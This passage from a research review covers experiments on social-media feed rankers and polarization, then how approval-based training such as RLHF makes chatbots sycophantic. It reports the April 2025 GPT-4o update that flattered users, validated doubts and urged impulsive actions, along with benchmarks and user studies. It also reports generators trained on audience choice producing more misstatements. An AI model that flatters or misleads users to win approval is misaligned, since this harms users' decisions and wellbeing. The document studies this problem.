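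| Change in standard deviations | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

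The first five effects of switching the ranker on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. For example, 25.2% of the people who switched to the ranked feed considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Gauthier's team attributes the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the ranker was on. The ranker showed them more posts by political activists than the chronological feed did, and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the ranker off therefore still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow.

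This explanation is plausible but not proven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news than the rest. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the result, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the team couldn't measure. The comparison for switching the ranker on covers only 1,206 people, and the team had data on followed accounts for only 556 of them. A more direct test would be to switch the ranker on for a random group and later switch it off.

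The conservative direction may also be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranker promoted highly engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. The ranker raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. This supports one possible explanation for the mismatch between Democrats' values and their feeds, that X's ranker favours some content whoever the user is.

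### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching from one kind of feed to another changes how much politics people see, who writes it and how popular it is. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) made a narrower change. *Science* published their results in 2025. In the summer of 2024, they recruited Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer, and 1,256 completed the study. A language model checked each political post for the eight attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used in their mock feeds, such as support for partisan violence. It counted posts as hostile if they expressed at least four of these attitudes. About a tenth of the posts participants saw were hostile by this standard.

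The experiment lasted ten days. The extension left every feed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down one group's feeds, which reduced that group's exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted about eleven hostile posts a day that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Chenyan Jia, who worked on both studies, told Northeastern University that the team had avoided removing posts because people might have objected to censorship.

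The group with fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. The group with more hostile posts ended up 2.48 degrees cooler, with an interval from 0.17 to 4.79. Piccardi and his co-authors compare these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported feeling less angry, by 5 points out of 100, and less sad, by 4 points. A survey after the experiment found no such difference in emotions over the previous week.

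About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But both intervals come close to zero, and it's hard to explain why reducing exposure by 91% had an effect of roughly the same size as raising it by 23%, when one might expect a change four times as large to have about four times the effect. The estimates may be too imprecise to show the difference. It could also matter that the inserted posts all took the participant's side, whereas the posts moved down could come from either side. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in feelings lasted.

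### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested different rankers over a longer period and on more sites. The team invited researchers to submit ranking methods, had academic judges assess them, picked three, and added two of its own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, the team's extension applied one of the five rankers, or none, to each participant's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

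The team's own two rankers only reordered what was already there. Uprank Bridging sorted posts and comments by the average of six qualities that Google's Perspective software detects, including compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracted points for bad qualities:

score = bridging qualities − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Divisive rhetoric includes fearmongering and moral outrage, while toxicity includes insults and threats. Suppose a furious but closely argued post scores 0.6 for bridging qualities, 0.6 for divisive rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity, and a plainer post scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging ranks the furious post first, because it gets 0.6 and the plainer post gets 0.4. The version with penalties ranks the plainer post first, because it gets 0.3 and the furious post gets 0.1.

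The three competition winners added posts from outside the user's feed. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as one by a well-known liberal who has doubts about immigration. Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted average Democrats and average Republicans would both value. Community Notes finds such agreement from people's actual ratings, but the Diverse Approval team did not systematically check the model's predictions. Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with a range of political leanings, on topics already in the user's feed. These stories made up at most 15% of the posts a user saw each day.

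In the table below, an asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. "Experience" is the Neely index of good and bad experiences on social media, and a negative number means a worse experience. The first two result columns are in standard deviations, and the others are in minutes per day.

| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit | All three sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
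| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.30* |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* | −0.19 |

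"Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had the largest effects on polarization. The penalties in the second ranker may have helped, since an otherwise identical ranker without them had a smaller effect, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Comparisons between these two reordering rankers and the other three are also uneven because the reordering rankers started in early September. The others started in early October on X and Reddit, and only on 21 October on Facebook, eight days before the pre-election survey opened.

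Taken together, the rankers raised people's trust in others in general by 1.7 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side, knowledge of the news or wellbeing. Even Add News did not improve news knowledge. Any improvement in wellbeing was probably no more than about 0.03 standard deviations. That is about half of what people gained by leaving Facebook in 2020, though the two experiments used different questions.

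### How reliable is a change of 0.027?

A fall of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile of polarization to the 49th. On the thermometer, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties averaged about 40 points and fell by about 1.5. Stray and his co-authors compare this to how much the gap usually grows in two and a half years. But the fall is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a very slight rise.

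The wider index, which also includes how comfortable people would be with friends from each party, meets the 5% standard with a p-value of about 0.02. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) registered ten primary outcomes before the experiment started. If the rankers had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one outcome would meet that standard. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in people's experience would meet that threshold, but the fall in polarization would not.

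The result is still worth taking seriously because the team preregistered its plan to pool all the rankers, so it didn't pick the most favorable comparison afterwards. All five estimates also point in the same direction, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share one control group.

Drop-out is a bigger concern. The registered plan was to recruit about 15,000 people and keep up to 80% of them until the last survey. 16,823 people completed the first survey, but only 5,700 completed the one before the election and 3,739 completed the last one in January. People dropped out at about the same rate whichever feed they had, which makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the feed with added news lost people who found it infuriating while the ordinary feed lost people who were bored, the remaining groups would differ even with similar drop-out rates. The team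 found no sign of such differences in participants' party, education, initial polarization and similar characteristics, but couldn't check traits it hadn't measured.

Participants also had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, and the team had to approach more than 250,000 people to find enough participants. The rankers couldn't change what participants saw on their phones, so the experiment altered only part of each person's feed.

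The evidence is weaker for Facebook and Reddit than for X. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X on their computer before the experiment, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 and was no longer significant. But it stayed at 0.027 when they left out only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, so heavy X users don't explain the whole effect.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's organisers expect a larger effect if a platform adopts one of these rankers. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform could also change feeds on phones, that less polarized people share less polarizing material, and that authors and politicians would adapt to the new ranking. The first point is fairly safe. The other two depend on how millions of people would respond, which no experiment on scattered individuals can test. Authors, for example,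 may learn to score well with a classifier without becoming any fairer.

### Why the studies reached different results

The experiments changed different things. A chronological feed stops favouring provocative posts but still includes the provocative accounts a person follows. A feed with fewer like-minded sources may show people more of their opponents' worst posts. Piccardi's team moved hostile posts directly, whereas neither of these changes targets hostility. The Challenge's organisers explain the difference between their results and Meta's in the same way.

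The accounts people already follow may matter too. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people left Facebook in 2018 and became less polarized. This result fits their explanation, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. But like the 2020 experiment on leaving Facebook, the 2018 experiment can't isolate one cause.

Some of the disagreement may be only apparent. Gauthier's team found no effect on an index of partisanship and affective polarization, but their published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.03 standard deviations in either direction. The Challenge's effect of 0.027 falls within that margin, so the two results are compatible.

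The studies also measured different outcomes. Feelings about the parties are fairly rigid, while views on a particular investigation or a foreign leader may be easier to change. In Gauthier's experiment, seven weeks of X's ranked feed changed opinions on current events but not feelings about the parties. If the experiment had measured only polarization, it would have shown no political effect.

Piccardi's 2.1 degrees and the Challenge's 1.5 are not directly comparable. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party alone, while the Challenge measured the gap in warmth between the two parties. About half of the Challenge's change seems to have come from people cooling towards their own side, so warmth towards opponents probably rose less than half as much as Piccardi's team found.

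### What a less polarizing feed costs

Companies might reasonably fear that a less hostile feed would be less engaging. In the 2020 experiments, the chronological feed reduced engagement without reducing polarization, which gives some grounds for that fear. Piccardi's team found no significant change in visits, time spent or likes in the 2024 version of their paper. In the *Science* version, The Decoder reports, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. In an earlier exploratory comparison, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than milder ones, which may explain why the loss was small.

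The Challenge's headline figures are a rise of 0.32 minutes (19 seconds) a day on X and falls of 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. These figures were published as results for all five rankers, but they are almost identical, to three decimal places, to those for the two reordering rankers alone. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, given how much the other three differ. If the headline figures describe only two rankers, the effect of all five on X was probably smaller. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise of 0.13 minutes.

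Overall, time spent fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, which was not quite statistically significant. The researchers estimated this figure separately, so it doesn't equal the sum of the changes on the three sites. The extension couldn't record phone use, and some of the missing minutes may have moved to phones.

The total matters less to a company that owns only one of the sites. Participants spent under six minutes a day on Facebook on their computers, so a loss of 0.37 minutes is about 7%. Facebook has previously dropped changes that reduced use, including the ranking based on what users judged "bad for the world". On X, the same kind of ranker seems to have increased use. Stray and colleagues infer that X could change its ranker to benefit society without reducing engagement. That may be right, but they don't know why the sites differ, and Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half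 a minute.

Among the five rankers, those that reduced polarization more did not appear to reduce time spent more. The two that most clearly reduced polarization barely changed total time on the three sites, while Diverse Approval reduced polarization least and total time most. This is only weak evidence because there are just five estimates and they are imprecise.

The drawbacks may fall more on users than on companies. Add News had the largest effect on polarization but also worsened people's reported experience the most. The organisers suggest that news about the other side may be depressing, or that they should have tested the rankers with users first. If a platform adopted Add News, its users would get a slightly worse feed in exchange for slightly better relations between the parties. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had almost the same effect on polarization with no significant loss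 of experience, so it is the more promising of the two for a platform to test on all its users' devices.

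## Training text generators on human approval

A text generator writes its own answers, unlike a feed ranker, so developers who want better answers have to change how it writes. They commonly do this by training it on people's judgements of sample answers.

### From comparisons to a trained generator

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of data and teaches it to imitate good answers written by people or existing models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

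One kind of reward signal comes from a reward model. Developers fit it to people's choices between answers to the same prompt, because people can't judge every answer that a generator writes during training. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two numbers into a predicted choice:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

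If two answers have the same number, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, the flattering answer's number should be about 0.41 higher. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The records don't include people's reasons, so a choice counts the same whether the answer was correct or merely pleasant.

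Developers then adjust the generator to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(new generator ‖ starting generator)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new generator has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over answers the new generator writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people compared. Without the penalty, training could produce strange text that gets a high score but nobody would like. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

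Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the starting generator gives the flattering one 20% of the time. If 60% of people prefer flattery, full optimisation multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.5^(1/β), where 1.5 is the ratio of 60 to 40. With β at 1, the new generator gives the flattering answer 27% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 94% of the time, although the share of people who prefer flattery is still 60%.

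### When flattery beats quality

Companies can combine approval with other signals, such as whether an answer is correct. Suppose a user asks for an opinion of her business plan, which has a serious flaw. A candid answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.6. A flattering answer has a quality of 0.4 and an approval of 0.75. If approval carries a share w of the reward:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

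When approval makes up half the reward (w = 0.5), the candid answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.575. When w is 0.8, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.68 to 0.64. The scores are equal when 0.8 − 0.2w = 0.4 + 0.35w, so the flattering answer scores higher once approval makes up more than about 73% of the reward.

That threshold assumes the company measures quality perfectly. If its tests detect only half the difference in quality and score the two answers at 0.7 and 0.5, the flattering answer wins once w is above about 57%. Measuring quality poorly therefore has much the same effect as giving approval too much weight.

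Naveed and Fain (2026) ran an experiment close to this example in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different written instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy before agreement, and two others called for mild and strong sycophancy, which is a generator's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. A default version had no such instructions. The table omits the mild version.

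| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate when the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to get one version's comments on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it less than the default.

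But the sycophantic versions did not get higher ratings than the default. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, even though their approval of the versions differed. The experiment could have missed moderate differences, since each study had only about 50 people per version. The objective version's instructions also told it to point out problems and hold its position, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its accuracy.

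### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly complained about unearned flattery. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to OpenAI, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

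The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially judged that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In terms of the example, w had passed the point at which the flattering response earns the higher reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain more simply that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

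Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, people preferred the new version and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, were more likely to come back to it daily. Staff responsible for the chatbot's tone said the new version felt off, but the company released it anyway.

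The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The company had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so the model was likely to do well on a test of user approval.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. In a later post, it announced tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good. This last commitment addresses the failure most directly, because staff had noticed the problem but the company put the metrics ahead of their judgement.

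Restoring the earlier version, from March, didn't end the problem. That version was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too "sycophant-y". Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to treat flattery as more than a fault of style, though they can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis.

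### Do people's choices teach flattery?

Much of a model's sycophancy may come from stages of training before it learns from human approval, although the GPT-4o case suggests that approval is the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy it had after training on preferences. For example, one model's score for preserving users' self-image rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during fine-tuning, then fell to 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

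This is good evidence against blaming preference training alone, but it doesn't rule out human approval as a cause. Developers sometimes fine-tune on answers written by existing models, which may have learned from people's approval. A new model could then learn flattery by imitating those answers, before any preference training. The open models also learned from fixed sets of comparisons, whereas OpenAI had added clicks from ChatGPT users.

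*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) used a language model to rate how agreeable each answer was in three datasets of human choices between two answers. The two answers were rated equally agreeable in most comparisons from two datasets and in a plurality from the third. When the ratings differed, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two of the datasets and 52% in the other.

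A preference of 59% is close to the 60% in the earlier example, where strong optimisation turned the preference into constant flattery. But people often preferred agreement when the user was right. If a reward model could recognise those cases, these preferences would not lead it to favour flattery elsewhere, though otherwise it might learn to reward agreement whether or not the user is right.

The results for mistaken users differed between datasets. When users were wrong about morals or relationships, choices in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which recruited people from five countries to study differences in values, choices went against agreement by 2.3 points. The prompts and instructions also differed, so who was choosing may not explain the whole gap. Developers can evidently get more or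 less sycophantic data by changing whom they ask and how.

### Training from written principles

Developers can also write down what they want as a principle, such as "correct the user when she is mistaken". A language model then scores or compares answers using that principle, and its results replace people's choices in training. Anthropic calls its version of this approach constitutional AI.

A developer using human comparisons has to infer from thousands of choices what people were rewarding, whereas anyone can read a written principle and object to it. But somebody must still choose the principles, and the judge must still interpret them.

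Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how that interpretation can go wrong. From 3,602 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to lead a judge to favour flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising them had made the model 2.95 percentage points more likely to agree when it should have corrected the user. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. Because the team chose values it expected to cause trouble, the result shows that kind-sounding principles can encourage flattery, but not that they usually do. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also found that training for warmth made models more sycophantic.

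By April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The principle did little good because the company was not testing whether new versions followed it.

### How sycophantic current models are

Researchers often measure sycophancy with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark built partly on these posts, found that in 42% of cases, eight models approved of behaviour that people had judged wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

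A newer comparison suggests that such tests may understate the sycophancy the public sees, because most researchers reach models through a developer interface, while most people use a website or an app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave the same posts to the consumer and developer versions of ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and found that the consumer versions were generally more sycophantic. One measure was how often a model cleared both people in a quarrel of blame when it was given each person's side in turn. DeepSeek reversed the general pattern on this measure, clearing both people 43% of the time in its consumer version and 82.3% of the time through the developer interface. A sycophancy score therefore applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

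These measures can also score politeness as sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that people's comments scored as more sycophantic after being rewritten to be more receptive to the other person's view, even though their conclusions didn't change. Politeness may therefore explain some of the gap between models and people on Reddit, where strangers can be blunt. It is a less likely explanation when a model's answers clear both sides of a quarrel of blame.

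Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, avoided the problem by having 106 models answer only yes or no. He asked about choices with two defensible options, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat, and compared a neutral question with one that ended in "right?". Older models tended to agree more often when the question ended in "right?", and newer ones less often. The change in agreement ranged from +4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol among OpenAI's models, and from +7 for Claude 3 Haiku to −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 among Anthropic's.

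That apparent progress depends on how the user states the preference. When Parikh's prompts said that the user had settled on Luna and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. The newer models seem to resist a particular wording rather than pressure to agree. Parikh suggests that if developers train against questions of this kind, a test that uses them will make the problem appear fixed. Because his questions have no wrong answer, they show that models are inconsistent, but not that they mislead anyone.

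### Does flattery lead to worse decisions?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested how sycophancy affects choices, using 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who chatted ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. The chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

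This is probably because the chatbot also gave people useful facts and some arguments they hadn't considered. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, it moved people less towards the middle, but even this version did not push them further apart than having no chatbot.

By contrast, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, that people were less willing to repair a quarrel after talking to a flattering chatbot than after talking to one that avoided flattery. Both results could be right, because a flattering adviser may be better than none but worse than a candid one. The subject may also matter, since a chatbot can give a user facts about investing that she didn't know, but in a quarrel it has heard only her side.

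People also don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions did no better than the default. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models, they found no rise in sycophancy over time. Approval seems to push developers away from strict candour and towards moderate agreement, beyond which more flattery no longer increases approval.

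### Loneliness, dependence and mood

A conversation can go well and still be part of a habit that does the user no good. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this in a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

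On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the season or anything else that happened that month could have caused these changes.

The finding that attracted the most attention is that people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how people had scored at the start. But participants chose how long to chat, so it is unclear from the trial whether the chatbot caused harm or people whose month went badly turned to it for company.

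The comparison between voices is cleaner, but still imperfect. At equal levels of use, people with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people with text, by 0.03 to 0.11 points on four- and five-point scales. But the engaging voice also led people to chat for longer, 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text, and comparing people at equal levels of use leaves out any effect of that extra time.

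*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports later trials, with 3,534 participants in total, that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship by adjusting the model's internal workings. Over four weeks, people's enjoyment of the relationship-seeking versions declined, while their attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship grew. The researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

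The model of impulsive and reflective selves predicts this pattern for feeds, which people keep using after they stop getting value from them. The pattern also shows that return visits can mislead as a measure of success, because a company that selected chatbots for attachment could choose one that people enjoyed less each week. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most enjoyment and attachment, so here too the most extreme version was not the most appealing.

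Some studies did find benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. In another study, daily texting with a companion helped less than texting with a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had briefly met beforehand. Students who used a wellness app for six weeks reported better wellbeing than students without it. Chatbots may therefore help people who would otherwise be alone, but may be a poor substitute for talking to someone.

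### What developers aim for, and who checks

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals, and pays attention to whether they return because that shows it is useful. The claim that return visits show usefulness is only partly convincing, since the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had also done well on that measure.

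In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating. ChatGPT now also suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

But commercial pressure continued. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, and OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end.

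Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that ran the earlier trial also found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated crises, but said it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. Klem and Peters cite a study that used SpiralBench, a benchmark for behaviours such as encouraging delusions, in 20-turn conversations with simulated users. In that study, the average intensity of ChatGPT's overt praise fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

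Such tests can catch a dangerous answer before release. But they score what a chatbot writes to simulated users, so they can't measure whether a month of use makes people lonelier. That still requires trials with people.

### Telling a chatbot what you want

A large advantage of chatbots over most feeds is that a user can explain her goals in words. The woman on X could ask ChatGPT to present the politician's case fairly and to tell her when her own objections are weak. Such instructions can work without retraining, and in Naveed and Fain's tests they raised accuracy under pressure from 59.6% to 81.9%. The people who rated the version given such instructions poorly hadn't asked for candour, and someone who had might like it better.

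A chatbot could become more likely to flatter a user who tells it about herself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points. If she describes her politics so that the chatbot can explain things in terms she cares about, it may also become more likely to agree with her when she is wrong.

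Her instructions also apply only to her own conversations, while the company chooses the model that everyone uses. If it trains that model on ratings, her reaction to a candid answer affects other users too. Suppose the chatbot tells her that one of her objections to the politician is false, and she gives the answer a thumbs-down in irritation. The company counts her rating against that answer, much as X treated her angry reply as a reason to show her more posts like the one that provoked it.

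## Generated text that competes for attention in feeds

The woman on X can ask a chatbot to be candid with her, but she has no say over the people who use one to write posts. They want readers, and the ranker largely determines which posts get them. If provocations spread and calm reports don't, writers have a reason to produce more provocations, and a text generator lets them do it with very little effort. This changes the pool of posts that the ranker draws from.

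### How ranking changes what people write

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the pool of available posts. Most experiments test whether a ranked feed changes its reader. Clementson treats engagement ranking as a "selection environment" in which some messages are rewarded, people who post learn what spreads, and the content available to everyone gradually changes. This would explain how experiments can find small effects on readers even if ranking does serious harm, because a change in what authors write reaches both groups, as it does in A/B tests.

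The pool of posts can change because authors write differently, or because authors whose posts do badly give up while others post more. Posts can become angrier without anyone intending it. The owner of a popular account could have a text generator write ten versions of each post, keep the ones that draw the most replies, and ask for more like them. If angry versions draw more replies, later batches will be angrier, even if the owner never reads them.

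The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend* describes this pressure from a writer's perspective. Its author, who writes about disinformation, learned to edit video, tried trending audio, and asked AI tools for opening lines, which she found "almost uniformly inaccurate and incendiary". She refuses to use clickbait, and a video that took her hours got 788 views. This is one person's experience, so it can't show that the content in feeds has changed overall.

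A worse pool of posts can spoil a feed even if its ranker is well designed. Suppose a ranker meant to select calm reports selects 90% of them, along with 5% of provocations. From 100 calm reports and 100 provocations, it selects 90 calm reports and 5 provocations, so about 95% of its selection is calm. If generators raise the number of provocations to 1,900, it still selects 90 calm reports but also 95 provocations, so less than half of its selection is calm, even though its error rates haven't changed. The selection would be worse still if authors learned to write provocations that the ranker misclassifies as calm reports.

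To test Clementson's argument, researchers would have to measure everything people post, because a ranker can change what appears in feeds without changing what anyone writes. They could study X's decision in July 2026 to favour replies between friends. If ragebait lost most of its reach, as Nikita Bier claimed, authors who relied on it should have written less of it in the following months, and authors who write mainly for friends should have changed their writing less. The American midterm elections in November complicate this comparison because they affect political authors most.

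A platform could run a cleaner test by assigning whole communities, whose members mostly read one another, to different rankers. The attention each author gets would then depend mostly on one ranker. The test should compare different rankers, not just ranked and chronological feeds, because authors also see likes and reposts in a chronological feed and may learn to seek them. The earlier experiment that hid toxic posts is only indirect evidence. Participants' own posts were less toxic, but the researchers had changed what participants read, not what the platform rewarded.

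### Training generators to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated the generator's part of this loop. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on the messages and picked one.

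The researchers trained each model to imitate the messages that the majority picked. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for misstatements and other problems. The table gives results for the second version. A 50% win rate would mean that training had made no difference to the audience.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Misstatements before training | Misstatements after training |
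|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
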